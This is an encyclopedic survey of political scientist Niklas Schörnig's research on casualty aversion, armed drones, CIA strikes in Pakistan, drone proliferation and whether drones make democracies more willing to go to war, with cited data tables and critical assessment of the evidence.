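# Niklas Schörnig's research on military robots, drones and autonomous weapons

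## Casualty aversion and the search for war without losses, 1995 to 2009

Niklas Schörnig is a German political scientist and economist who studies military technology and its effects on international security. Since 2005 he has worked at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, in German HSFK), a member of the Leibniz Association of publicly funded research institutes. That year he also completed his doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt with a dissertation on American defence industrial policy in the 1990s. His Berlin Science Week speaker profile, *Niklas Schörnig* (2024), lists drones, military AI and modern weapon systems as his subjects. Sauer (2012) introduces him in *On Democracies and Drones* as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who argue for limits on military robots.

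In much of his work, Schörnig asks why Western democracies in particular want uncrewed weapons. He gives most weight to their governments' fear of losing soldiers. He published evidence of that fear in 2006, four years before his main report on military robots.

An unmanned system is a military vehicle or weapon platform with no person on board, whether someone steers it from a distance or it acts by itself. A drone is an unmanned aircraft, and in Schörnig's early texts a human steers it remotely. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The American Reaper is a drone but not an autonomous weapon, because a crew at a distant base flies it and decides when to fire. Arms control means agreed limits on the development, possession, export or use of weapons. It is a broader and usually more modest aim than disarmament, which means eliminating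 weapons.

### Postheroic warfare, risk transfer and wars of choice

The debate was already a decade old when Schörnig took up the subject. The American strategist Edward Luttwak opened it in 1995 with a *Foreign Affairs* article on what he called postheroic warfare, meaning war waged by societies that no longer accept heavy losses of their own soldiers. In *The Casualty-Aversion Myth*, Lacquement (2004) summarises Luttwak's largely demographic explanation: American families had shrunk since the Second World War, and parents resist military operations that might endanger their children. Luttwak did not welcome this reluctance and wanted a new mentality that would "inject unheroic realism into military endeavor" and so make governments less timid about using force. The sociologist Bröckling (2015) points out in *Heldendämmerung* that Luttwak's purpose was to keep war possible, not to prevent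 it.

Bröckling doubts that the heroic age is over. Armies still need people who will risk their lives, so they keep honouring those who do. In February 2013 the Pentagon announced a medal for drone crews and others who fight from a distance, and ranked it above the Purple Heart, the decoration for soldiers wounded in combat. Veterans' associations protested, and two months later the Pentagon withdrew it.

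Schörnig's term is "casualty aversion", the reluctance of a public or its leaders to accept deaths among their own soldiers. The word "postheroic" does not appear on the slides of the lectures he gave on the subject in 2013 and 2014. To call a society postheroic is to judge it as a whole, whereas casualty aversion can vary from war to war, and researchers can try to measure it.

Schörnig took the idea of risk transfer from the British sociologist Martin Shaw, who argued in 2005 that Western states now fight by shifting the dangers of war from their own soldiers onto others. The essay *Risikotransfer-Kriege* (2011), in the German journal *vorgänge*, identifies these others as chiefly enemy troops, but also civilians on the enemy's side. In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, for example, pilots had orders to stay at 15,000 feet, which protected them but, as Lacquement notes, made aiming harder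 and so accidental civilian deaths more likely. Those deaths still matter in Shaw's scheme, because pictures of dead civilians can ruin a war's legitimacy at home. Schörnig writes in *Die Revolution in Military Affairs und ihre Folgen* (2014) that Western militaries are therefore expected to fight from a distance, lose none of their own soldiers and keep civilian deaths down, all under constant media observation.

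The third idea is Lawrence Freedman's distinction between wars of necessity, which a state fights for its survival, and wars of choice, such as humanitarian interventions. After 1989 Western states mostly fought wars of choice and lost very few people. Schörnig contrasts the millions of deaths expected from a war between the Cold War blocs with about 200 allied dead in the Gulf War of 1991, no NATO losses in Kosovo, and 138 American dead in Iraq in 2003 up to the end of major combat. The public could easily come to judge the next war against these low numbers.

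Every army wants to keep its soldiers alive, but Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, give two reasons why democracies should be especially averse to casualties. The first, which is much easier to test, is electoral. Mounting deaths erode support for a mission, and elected leaders have more to fear from that than autocrats do. The second is moral. Liberal democracies rest on the idea that each individual has rights, including a right to physical integrity, so they should find it harder to sacrifice soldiers' lives.

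### The advertisement study of 2006

Few researchers had systematically tested whether casualty aversion influences what states do. In *The Vision of War without Casualties*, Schörnig and Lembcke (2006) looked for it in advertisements in *Jane's International Defence Review*, a trade magazine for the military and the arms industry. They compared 587 advertisements for weapon systems from Western-style democracies, published in fifteen volumes from 1989 to 2003.

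They wanted to explain why some advertisements argued that the product protects soldiers and others did not. Boeing made this kind of argument in a 2002 advertisement, which Schörnig later showed to audiences. It promised that "aircrews will no longer have to be put at risk" on the most dangerous missions.

A simple count of such promises per year would mislead if, say, the mix of products on sale had changed in the meantime. Schörnig and Lembcke therefore used a multivariate analysis, with controls for the most prominent factors that other scholars had brought into the casualty debate. In its simplest form, the linear probability model, such an analysis looks like this:

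P(protection argument) = α + δ(year) + βX

Here X stands for the control variables and δ for the effect of the year in which the advertisement appeared. The base year is 1989, so its δ is zero and every other year's δ measures the difference from 1989. If δ for 1999 were 0.20, an advertisement from 1999 would be 20 percentage points more likely to mention protecting soldiers than an otherwise comparable one from 1989. A linear model can produce impossible probabilities, below zero or above one. The usual remedy is a logit model, which works with the logarithm of the odds and keeps predictions within bounds. Schörnig, in *Why do Western States Love (Military) Robots?* (2013), a lecture at a winter school on arms control, plotted the yearly effects from both models side by side. (His slide calls the magazine "Jane's Defence Monthly", which is a slip.)

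Schörnig and Lembcke concluded that casualty aversion was an important selling argument for modern Western weapons and had become more important since the end of the Cold War. Their sample is a reasonable size overall but small for comparing individual years, with an average of about 39 advertisements a year. If the 1989 advertisements were unusual, every later estimate would shift up or down. A rise that persists over many years is therefore more believable than the exact figure for any single year.

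Advertisements have one advantage over speeches and opinion polls as evidence of what states want, because firms pay for them in the hope of a sale. Arms firms sell to a small number of governments and have good reason to learn what those customers want to hear. If they increasingly advertise the protection of soldiers, they probably believe that buyers care more about it. But an advertisement does not show whether a ministry bought the weapon, or bought it for that reason, and advertising themes can spread because firms copy each other. The study also sampled only Western-style democracies, so it cannot establish that they differ from autocracies in this respect.

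The study also doesn't directly measure voters' views, because the readers of *Jane's* are officers, officials and engineers. It measures what sellers think these professional buyers want, and the buyers may in turn be guessing at what the public will accept.

### The casualty trap

Kümmel and Leonhard (2005) observe in *Casualties and Civil-Military Relations* that casualties were marginal to the German debate about the armed forces and society during the 1990s. Casualties became more important to the debate with the deployment to Afghanistan. By the autumn of 2009, more than 30 German soldiers had died there, and public approval of the deployment had fallen from 64 to 50 percent within a year.

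Schörnig used the term *Opferfalle*, or casualty trap, for the predicament of a government whose soldiers keep dying in a war for which the public is less and less willing to accept deaths. Each loss adds to the political pressure on the government. The term appears in the title of his 2009 paper on German deaths in Afghanistan, which PRIF announced in English as *German Government Trapped by Rising Casualty Figures*. *Risikotransfer-Kriege* credits him with a longer version, *Opfersensibilitätsfalle* ("casualty-sensitivity trap"), as early as 2007.

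Schörnig's 2013 lecture helps to explain when that pressure is strongest. Casualty aversion is higher, he said, when the war is one of choice, when the main parties disagree about it, when the soldiers are conscripts, and when the mission shows no visible progress towards its stated goals. The last condition reinforces itself, because a government that keeps its troops in camp to save lives gives up the progress that might have justified the risk, which makes the next death look even more pointless.

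Schörnig names three ways to reduce casualties among a country's own soldiers. The first, "outsourcing", hands dangerous work to private contractors, whose deaths attract less attention than those of soldiers. *Risikotransfer-Kriege* puts the number of private security employees in the Iraq war at 100,000, the largest contingent after the American forces. The second is a "division of labour" in which local allies fight on the ground with support from Western aircraft. The United States did this in Afghanistan in 2001, with small teams of special forces directing air strikes for Afghan militias. This quickly unseated the Taliban government, but in Lacquement's view the lack of American ground troops at Tora Bora that December let large numbers of al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters escape, possibly including Osama bin Laden.

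Contractors and allies have aims of their own, so a government that relies on them gives up some control over how they fight, which limits their use. Technology, the third way to avoid losses, seems not to have this problem, because a remotely steered machine can go in a soldier's place and remain under the control of its own side's operator. By 2014 Schörnig had added special forces and cyberwar to the list, but the option he examined at length, in *Robot Warriors* (Schörnig 2010), was what he called "robotization". This option also led him and Sauer to ask whether drones make war more likely.

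### Is the public really averse to casualties?

All of this assumes that casualty aversion exists. Lacquement, a US Army lieutenant colonel who taught strategy at the Naval War College, calls it a myth. He accepts that elites believe in it, as interviews with members of Congress, officials, journalists and officers repeatedly show. But he denies that ordinary Americans recoil from casualties regardless of the cause.

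His most striking evidence is a survey by Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi from 1998 and 1999. They asked 623 military officers, 683 civilian leaders without military service and 1,001 members of the public how many American military deaths would be acceptable in three hypothetical missions.

| Mission | Military elite | Civilian elite | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
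| Prevent Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

The public named the highest number in all three cases. Its figure was about 16 percent above the officers' for Taiwan, but 24 times as high for Congo, the clearest war of choice of the three. The gap was therefore widest in the kind of war where casualty aversion is supposed to matter most.

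I would not lean hard on the absolute numbers.

The question reminded respondents of the death tolls of earlier wars, up to roughly 400,000 in the Second World War, and such high figures tend to raise people's answers. Respondents also faced no consequences for the number they named in a telephone survey. The contrast between the groups is more reliable, since everyone was asked about the same hypothetical missions.

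Lacquement also draws on Eric Larson's *Casualties and Consensus*, a study of American opinion on military operations from the Second World War to Somalia. Larson found that people weigh the expected benefits of an operation against its losses, and that agreement or disagreement among political leaders strongly influences their judgment. Deaths did not make the public rush to withdraw, and even over Vietnam and Somalia it preferred an orderly withdrawal to a hasty one.

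Sauer and Schörnig also cite Larson, but for the other half of the finding, that people tolerate fewer deaths when less is at stake. They accept that any democratic public will bear heavy losses in a war for survival, and they call publics "casualty-phobic" only insofar as deaths seem unnecessary or in vain. The survey fits their view reasonably well, since the public would accept about a third as many deaths for Congo as for Taiwan. It also fits Lacquement's view, because the figure for Congo is still almost 7,000 deaths. The two sides disagree less about the psychology of voters than the word "myth" suggests.

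Lacquement and Schörnig differ more over how much freedom leaders have. Lacquement thinks they have a great deal and fail to use it. In Kosovo, President Clinton announced on the first night that he did not intend to use ground troops, which allowed Serbian forces to disperse and hide. The Army's Apache helicopters never received permission to attack. Lacquement suspects that riskier tactics would have ended the war sooner and perhaps with fewer deaths overall, though he admits that this is a counterfactual. Schörnig starts from the premise that politicians must take account of public opinion and mostly face wars of choice, in which it is harder to justify sacrifice convincingly.

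The elites' belief may be all that matters for weapons purchases. A minister who wrongly thinks that voters will punish every death has the same reason to buy a machine that spares soldiers as a minister who is right. Even if Lacquement's objection is correct, the advertisement study is therefore still evidence about buyers, though not about the public. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. If leaders have misjudged their voters, they could explain the mission and accept the risk instead of looking for a technical way to avoid it. Schörnig called for something similar in 2009, a fair and factual debate about what the Afghanistan deployment was meant to achieve and whether it could.

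## The 2010 report "Robot Warriors" and the spread of drones

In *Robot Warriors*, which PRIF published in 2010 as number 100 in its report series, Schörnig examined the technical way out of the casualty trap and warned that it could harm the states that took it. He counted more than 45 states that had drones or were developing them. According to *Militär im 21. Jahrhundert* (2011), the number of military unmanned aircraft had risen since 2003 from a few to more than 7,000, and that of ground robots to more than 12,000. Armies wanted these machines for work that is "dirty, dull, or dangerous", such as watching a road all day or approaching a suspected bomb.

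Schörnig noticed that armies were arming machines that had previously only observed, and that they were giving the machines more control. Operators were moving from flying aircraft to supervising them. Together these trends lead towards an armed machine that needs no operator, and Schörnig asked who would be responsible if it killed someone.

Schörnig thought drones appealed most to Western states, because governments worried about casualties could use them to keep a campaign politically possible, or preserve its "conductibility", as he put it. According to a second text from 2010, only a few of the more than 40 states that then owned military drones were outside the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. This offers some support for his explanation, but rich countries also had the money and the electronics industry to build drones early, whatever their voters thought about casualties.

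Besides responsibility for machine decisions, the report raises three concerns. The CIA's strikes in Pakistan were legally disputed, the spread of drones could destabilise tense regions, and governments that owned drones might use force more readily. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) still calls this last effect unclear.

Schörnig proposed arms control, starting with voluntary limits, and thought the West had to act before its technological advantage "melts away". A state that is ahead can offer restraint in return for the restraint of others and has a large say in the rules. Its rivals have less reason to listen once they own the weapon too. But the leading state also gives up the most by stopping, so it is least willing to make an agreement when the timing is best. Schörnig doubted that arms control could succeed if even Germany, long one of its strongest advocates, was "jumping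 on the drone bandwagon".

He discussed similar topics in a short German paper that same year, *Die Automatisierung des Krieges*. PRIF's summary, *The Automation of War*, begins with robots that scout or clear mines and presents armed robots acting on their own against people as increasingly likely. It names China and Iran as countries making great efforts to build up their own robot forces.

### How the armed drone shortened the path to an attack

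Schörnig and Harald Müller, then on PRIF's executive board, explain the origins of armed drones in *Drohnenkrieg* (2010), an article for Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). They treat drone war as a continuation of the "revolution in military affairs", the American-led effort to win wars through superior technology. This effort began in the Cold War as a response to the larger armies of the Warsaw Pact. Müller and Schörnig divide the revolution into four technical elements: hiding one's own forces, better reconnaissance, precise weapons, and a network through which all units share data. They consider the network central because it shortens the sensor-to-shooter gap, the time between detecting a target and attacking it.

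When the sensor and the weapon are on different aircraft, an attack takes several steps. A reconnaissance aircraft finds the target and sends pictures to a command post. Officers there identify the target, approve an attack and choose a weapon. A fighter jet or missile must then travel to the area, and a jet's crew has to find the target again. Better networks had reduced this process from days or hours to a few minutes, but a moving target could still be far away by then, since a car driving at 60 kilometres per hour covers ten kilometres in ten minutes.

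The Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air power, recounts that in the autumn of 2000 the authorities twice believed that unarmed American Predator drones had Osama bin Laden in view, but could not organise a strike in time. A Predator launched its first Hellfire missile on 16 February 2001, before the attacks of 11 September, according to IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021).

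The crew of an armed drone can both watch a target and fire on it, so no second aircraft has to fly in and find the target again. The only remaining delays are the time people need to decide and the missile's short flight, so Müller and Schörnig regard the gap between finding a target and striking it as practically closed. Human judgment then becomes the main delay, which gives armies a reason to automate it too.

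The drone can also stay in the air for up to 20 hours and watch several possible targets, so its crew can choose when to attack. In principle this protects bystanders, since the crew can hold fire until they have left. All of this depends on the enemy having no serious air defences, and by 2010 armed drones had flown only against such enemies.

The revolution in military affairs seemed finished when Donald Rumsfeld resigned as US defence secretary in 2006. High-tech forces had defeated the Iraqi army quickly, but they were poorly suited to fighting guerrillas who planted roadside bombs. By September 2010 more than 6,800 Western soldiers had died in Iraq and Afghanistan. Drones made the high-tech approach attractive again because they could search for ambushes and bombs from the air and attack insurgents immediately.

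### The CIA strikes in Pakistan

The strikes on suspected militants in Pakistan's border region with Afghanistan were the main example available to Schörnig in 2010. Müller and Schörnig give a total of nine strikes from 2004 to 2007, 36 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 76 in the first nine months of 2010. According to *Drone Wars* (2010), CIA director Leon Panetta called the programme "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

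The legal dispute is mainly about whether the border region was part of a war. In an armed conflict, a state may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, as long as it distinguishes them from civilians and the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. Outside an armed conflict, it may kill only as a last resort to protect life. The US government argued that it was at war with al-Qaeda and its allies and was defending itself. Critics replied that a war in Afghanistan does not make the law of war apply to a suspect in whatever country he enters. Müller and Schörnig presumed that Pakistan's government had quietly consented to the strikes. Consent would weaken the objection that they violated Pakistan's sovereignty, but it would not settle whether the United States could lawfully kill the people it targeted.

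*Robot Warriors* describes considerable disagreement among experts. In *Vom Ende her denken!* (March 2013), Schörnig went further, writing that European international lawyers, at least, largely agreed that the targeted killings in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were illegal. He did not think the drone itself was the legal problem, because using it in a lawful armed conflict breaks no rule. The debate continued after the campaign in Pakistan had peaked. *Drones Under International Law* (2022) looks back on ten years of debate among lawyers and criticises the secrecy about civilian deaths.

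That secrecy is one reason nobody knows how many civilians died. Common Dreams' *Drone Wars and Buffalo Urine* (May 2010) reported estimates ranging from about 30 civilian deaths, by the *Long War Journal*, to more than a thousand, by Pakistani sources. The New America Foundation estimated that civilians made up about 30 percent of all deaths. Part of the disagreement is over who counts as a militant, since many men in the region carry guns and a family may have given a Taliban member a meal and a bed.

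Later totals are closer together but still far apart. For the 430 confirmed strikes between 2004 and 2018, the encyclopedia article *American drone strikes in Pakistan* gives these figures:

| Organisation | Civilians killed |
|---|---|
| Long War Journal | 158 |
| New America Foundation | 245–303 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 424–969 |

In 2013 Schörnig cited the Bureau's estimate that roughly one in four people killed by drones in Pakistan was a civilian. The article also gives about 2,000 to 3,500 militants killed. Using that range, the civilian share is 11 to 33 percent with the Bureau's totals and 4 to 7 percent with the *Long War Journal*'s. One in four is a reasonable reading of the Bureau's data, but the Bureau's count is the highest of the three. The New America Foundation's final figures imply a share of roughly a tenth, far below its 2010 estimate. Later strikes may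 have killed fewer civilians, or the foundation may have changed how it classified the dead.

Accurate missiles do not guarantee an accurate campaign, because a missile can hit the right house while its intended target is somewhere else. For example, according to *Drone Wars*, killing Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, in 2009 took sixteen strikes over fourteen months, and between 207 and 321 other people died before one succeeded. Müller and Schörnig noted that even human rights organisations accepted that drones caused relatively few civilian deaths, provided that crews used small warheads and followed procedures to spare civilians. According to the German research group IMI (2019), Schörnig later qualified this, saying that attackers increasingly used more powerful bombs against important targets, which cancelled out the gain in precision.

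Müller and Schörnig also doubted that the strikes would work. Some supporters had hoped that insurgents would feel helpless and give up, but roadside bombings and suicide attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan had increased throughout the wars. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, also thought drone strikes were the wrong way to fight insurgents. The encyclopedia article, by contrast, lists a substantial fall in insurgent activity in Pakistan by 2017. Neither trend is strong evidence about the effect of drones alone, because troop surges in Afghanistan and the Pakistani army's ground offensives happened in the same years.

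### What happened to the Western lead

The call for early limits rested on a forecast that the West's lead would be short. Müller and Schörnig expected opponents to share in technical progress after a delay, and mentioned drone attacks by Hamas on Israel. There were already signs of this in August 2010, when Rogers (2010), in *An asymmetrical drone war*, pointed out that Iran and the Lebanese militia Hizbollah had joined the drone race.

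Counts of "drone states" vary widely because some include any small surveillance aircraft and others only large or armed models. The 76 below is an American figure that Schörnig cited in 2013. The figures for use in combat come from *Technical, Military, and Political Developments in the Field of Drones* (2024), a chapter by the German arms control research network CNTR.

| Year | What the count covers | States |
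|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own or are developing drones | more than 45 |
| 2013 | Own drones of any size | 76 |
| 2014 | Have used armed drones | 3 |
| 2023 | Have used armed drones | 20 |

The jump from 45 to 76 is weak evidence of spread, since the two counts may not include the same kinds of aircraft. The CNTR series is better evidence because it applies one criterion throughout. Until 2014 only the United States, Israel and Britain had used armed drones. Pakistan followed in 2015, then Nigeria, Iran, Turkey, Azerbaijan and Iraq by 2017. Russia and France joined in 2019 and Ukraine in 2022. France is the only West European state among the 17 newcomers. The total of 20 may be too low, because a 2020 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, also lists Egypt and Saudi Arabia among the states reported to have used drones since 2015.

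China exported relatively cheap armed drones to many buyers, particularly in the Middle East. It remained outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of missiles and large drones. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) also lists Iran, Russia, Turkey, Pakistan and South Korea among the countries that started their own programmes. Schörnig correctly predicted that the near-monopoly on armed drones would end, which it did within about a decade.

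In 2010, Müller and Schörnig anticipated more sophisticated aircraft, such as stealthy drones like the British Taranis and drones capable of air combat. In Ukraine, however, large armed drones of the Reaper's class soon lost most of their value because air defences can shoot them down easily. Russia instead fires large numbers of simple Iranian Shahed drones, which fly into their targets like cruise missiles. A single missile for the American Patriot air defence system costs more than five million dollars, so a defender can run short of money or missiles even if it hits most of its targets.

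Smaller drones changed the fighting at the front. Both sides used tens of thousands of them in 2023, and Ukraine announced plans to build a million in 2024. Pilots use an onboard camera to steer many of these drones into vehicles or trenches. CNTR cites unofficial Russian sources saying that six to ten were enough, on average, to destroy a Russian tank. Much of the technology comes from the civilian market, and a university aviation department could assemble such drones from freely available parts.

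Schörnig anticipated some of this, though more clearly in 2013 than in 2010. In *Vom Ende her denken!* he wrote that drones did not always have to be high-tech, and asked whether people should prepare for terrorist attacks that used fairly simple ones. He also thought surprising uses could matter more than owning the best system. The Islamic State later dropped grenades from small drones on US forces in Iraq, which is close to what he had in mind. He did not predict that states would build cheap drones by the million and use them up like ammunition, although he expected uses that nobody could yet imagine.

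The limits Schörnig wanted did not arrive in time. In 2020 the United States stopped applying the strictest export rule to large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes export controls as lagging behind the technology. Earlier Western restraint might have slowed the trade in large armed drones, although China could still have supplied many of the buyers. It would have done much less to limit small drones, because hobbyists can buy the parts. In 2013 Schörnig had asked how well drones would protect German soldiers once the enemy had them too. Soldiers in Ukraine now live with the sound of small drones overhead and often cannot tell whose they are.

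## Why democracies want drones and how this may backfire, 2012 to 2014

*Robot Warriors* explained Western interest in drones mainly by the fear of losing soldiers. In 2012 Schörnig and Frank Sauer, a political scientist at Bundeswehr University Munich, developed this into a broader theory in "Killer drones: The 'silver bullet' of democratic warfare?", published in *Security Dialogue*. They argued that drones appeal to democracies because they seem to be cheap, to keep soldiers alive and to make it easier to obey the laws of war. But they expected each advantage to turn into its opposite over time.

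### How the democratic peace can also lead to war

Democratic peace theory explains why democracies almost never fight one another. Much of it goes back to Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. Kant argued that citizens who have to do the fighting, pay for it and repair the damage would be very cautious about starting a war. In 1983 the political scientist Michael Doyle reported that democracies had hardly ever fought each other since at least 1815.

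Democracies, however, often fight non-democracies. If voters' caution fully explained the peace between democracies, it should prevent many of these wars too. Harald Müller called this an antinomy, meaning that the same premise can lead to both a conclusion and its opposite. Some scholars had read Kant as predicting that war would vanish once citizens had to consent to it, but Sauer and Schörnig point out that he promised only that citizens would be cautious. People who weigh a war's burdens against its benefits will refuse one that would burden them heavily, but they may well accept one that would not.

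Sauer and Schörnig make this argument in words, but a simple inequality shows the logic. Suppose a leader goes to war if

p × B > M + L

where p is the probability of winning, B the value of winning, M the cost in money and L the political cost of losing soldiers. With p = 0.6, B = 100, M = 30 and L = 40, the expected gain is 60 and the cost is 70, so the leader stays at peace. If drones reduce L to 10, the cost falls to 40 and the same leader goes to war, although neither the leader's values nor the voters' have changed. An autocrat who can ignore most deaths might have had an L of 10 all along and would have attacked with or without drones. This is why the theory expects drones to change the behaviour of democracies most.

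Democracies' respect for individual rights makes them reluctant to kill, but it also gives them a reason to intervene against a government that massacres its own people. Researchers call such interventions "democratic wars".

### Cheap drones and expensive competition

A drone needs no life-support system, and its pilot costs less to train than a fighter pilot. These savings should matter most to democracies if, as some statistical studies find, they spend less on their armed forces in peacetime. Sauer and Schörnig accept that finding only for the sake of argument, since the US defence budget is an obvious reason to doubt it.

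Sauer and Schörnig then question whether drones are cheap. People still have to launch, steer, recover and repair the aircraft and analyse its pictures, and a single Predator or Reaper can require as many as 170 people, according to a 2011 article by the journalist David Axe. The word "unmanned" is therefore misleading. However, the figure does not prove that drones cost more than crewed aircraft, because those also need mechanics and image analysts, and Sauer and Schörnig give no comparable figure for them.

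Their other argument about cost is that imitating costs less than innovating. Democracies have competitive civilian industries that try out many technical solutions, and their armies adapt the best ones. The innovator therefore pays for the failures as well as the successes. An imitator can wait to see which designs work, copy them and replace expensive components with civilian ones. Authoritarian governments are well placed to do this because they can put large resources into refining a proven design. China copied existing models for its first few drones, and by 2010 it was displaying around 25 types at arms shows.

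NATO states made copying easier by rushing immature drones into service. Many crashed, and a wreck can end up with a rival or on the black market, as the loss of an American drone in Iran in 2011 illustrated. Once imitators catch up, the innovators have to invest again to restore their lead, so total spending may keep rising even if each drone is cheap. In his 2013 lecture, Schörnig cited a market forecast for 2010 to 2016 in which spending on unmanned aircraft grew by 18 percent and defence spending as a whole by 0.72 percent.

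China's later success as an exporter of cheap armed drones fits this account well. But the same problem arises with fighter jets and most other weapons, and a ten-year lead can still be worth paying for. The argument is a good reason to doubt that drones will save money, but it does not follow that a democracy would be better off letting others develop them first.

### Fewer dead soldiers, but perhaps more wars

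Drones protect soldiers by removing them from the battlefield, but Sauer and Schörnig see two ways in which their use could still lead to deaths among a democracy's own people. First, enemies who cannot reach the soldiers may retaliate against civilians. This would be a bad exchange for a democracy, which usually values the lives of its civilians even more than those of its soldiers. The legal scholar Paul Kahn warned in 2002 that Western superiority itself created the conditions for more terrorism. Second, drone strikes could rally the local population behind the extremists.

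The best available evidence does not support the fear of retaliation as a general rule. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2022) compared eighteen countries over eighteen years, up to 2019, and found that armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism. The study used two-way fixed effects, a method that controls for stable differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them in the same year. This method cannot rule out that governments improved their police or intelligence services at the same time as they bought drones. Some individual attacks may also have been revenge for a drone strike, even if there was less terrorism on average.

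The more important danger is that leaders will start wars they would otherwise have avoided. Sauer and Schörnig's example is Libya in 2011, where the United States took part in a NATO air campaign. Under the War Powers Act of 1973, a president needs Congress's approval to keep forces in hostilities for more than about two months. The Obama administration argued it did not need this approval because the operation was limited, involved no American ground troops and put no American soldiers at risk.

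Low risk thus helped the president avoid a democratic check, as the theory would predict. But the example is weaker evidence about drones than it seems, because crewed aircraft also took part. The lawyers' argument depended on the absence of danger, and air superiority over a weak opponent can provide that even with pilots on board. NATO had already fought over Kosovo without losing anyone in combat.

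### Is it fair to kill without risk?

In principle, drones make it easier to spare civilians, as the laws of war require. Sauer and Schörnig doubt this, partly because of the civilian deaths in Pakistan. They also discuss a deeper objection by Kahn. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong personally and perhaps had no choice about fighting. According to Kahn, they may do so because each side threatens the other and each may defend itself. A drone pilot on another continent is in no such danger, so Kahn concluded that riskless warfare resembles policing and should follow the much stricter rules that apply to the police.

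Kahn's principle would also forbid long-range artillery and cruise missiles if it required mutual risk between the individual killer and victim. It is more plausible if it requires mutual risk between whole armies. On that reading, a drone that protects a patrol under fire raises no special problem, because its side is taking risks on the ground, but the CIA's campaign in Pakistan is much harder to defend.

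Others draw the opposite moral conclusion, that soldiers should get every available protection. *Of Men and Machines* (2014), an essay on military robots, sets out their argument that soldiers who help terrorism victims or persecuted people have not forfeited their own right to life, so their state should keep them as far from the fighting as it can.

Sauer and Schörnig agree that states owe their troops the best protection available, but they worry about how drones affect the earlier decision to send troops at all. A minister can have a duty to equip soldiers with drones once a war has begun, even if having drones made the minister too quick to start it. Anyone who thinks that democracies intervene too rarely against mass murder may welcome a lower threshold for using force. Sauer and Schörnig mention this possibility in a footnote but do not pursue it.

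In 2013 Schörnig used what he called the "Keynes problem" to explain why democracies don't hold back from using drones, even if drones harm them in the long run. The name refers to the economist's remark that in the long run we are all dead. Drones bring immediate benefits, while the damage comes later, when the politicians responsible will be elder statesmen or dead. The 2012 article had ended with some hope that public debate would correct this. A few months later he told his audience that disarmament was "virtually impossible" and arms control very hard, and suggested a code of conduct for the use of unmanned systems.

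### Did democracies really want drones more than other states?

The 2012 article starts from the observation that most states with medium or heavy drones were democracies. The 2011 edition of *The Military Balance*, a yearbook by the London institute IISS, listed 34 such states. Of these, 24 (71 percent) scored at least 6 on the Polity IV index, which runs from −10 (strongly autocratic) to 10 (strongly democratic). In his lecture, Schörnig repeated the count with the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Lebanon and Turkey do not count as democracies on that index, which leaves 22 (65 percent).

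These shares are meaningful only when compared with the share of democracies among all states. By the Polity threshold, slightly under 60 percent of all states were democracies at the time, so a random group of 34 would have contained 19 or 20. By the Economist's index, slightly under half were, which would give about 16. On either measure, the group had only five or six more democracies than a random one would have had.

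Wealth explains much of the surplus. The table sorts Schörnig's 34 states by the World Bank income groups of the time and uses the Polity scores. The shares in the last column are approximate.

| Group of states | Democracies among drone owners | Democracies among all states in the group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 of 34 (71%) | just under 60% |
| High income | 16 of 17 (94%) | about 80% |
| Middle and low income | 8 of 17 (47%) | about half |

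Among poorer states, democracies were no more likely than others to own drones. Among rich states, democracies were somewhat overrepresented. A proportional share would have been about 14 of the 17 owners, and democracies exceeded it by only two or three countries, which is too few to support a theory about democracy.

Larger statistical studies of armed drones have had similar results. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, examined which countries sought or obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Regime type had no significant effect until 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to seek and obtain the drones, because China had entered the market and supplied these countries more readily. Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* puts the difference at more than eight to one and notes that nine of China's eleven customers were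 non-democracies when they first bought armed drones. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, had found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones, and that technological capacity strongly predicted who would get the most advanced models.

Sauer and Schörnig argued that being able to afford drones doesn't by itself explain why democracies build them, because every budget is limited and someone must choose what to buy. In 2004, for example, the US Army cancelled the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, in favour of drones that were slower and less advanced. The example shows that armies don't always buy the most sophisticated machine, but it is weak evidence for casualty aversion in particular, because the Army could have preferred drones because they were cheaper or could stay in the air longer.

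Schörnig's own explanation broadened over the next two years. In the outline of his 2013 lecture, he promises seven reasons for the Western interest in robots, but he numbers only six on the slides. Four had already appeared in the article: lower cost, fewer deaths among one's own soldiers, fewer civilian deaths, and compliance with the law. He added the West's lead in robotics and computing, and a cultural fascination with robots that toys and science fiction have encouraged.

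He also presented a study of how the Australian press discussed the country's drone purchases. It sorted 53 news articles from 1999 to 2010 by the arguments they contained, including military capabilities, casualties, cost and new tasks such as fighting piracy. This shows which arguments reached the public, but not which ones persuaded the defence ministry. The sample averages four or five articles a year, which is too few to reveal a trend.

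In the 2014 book chapter *Liberal Preferences as an Explanation for Technology Choices*, Schörnig combined the two kinds of explanation. "Technology push" means states adopt a weapon because it has become possible and rivals may get it too. "Mission pull" means they look for a weapon that suits the wars they want to fight. He accepted that push explains the worldwide spread of drones well, but thought it could not explain why they first became popular or why Western democracies promoted them from the beginning. This version of his argument is easier to defend, because the United States, Israel and Britain were the first to use armed drones. But it rests on very few countries, and two of them were fighting long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq when they began to rely on drones.

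### Testing whether drones lower the threshold

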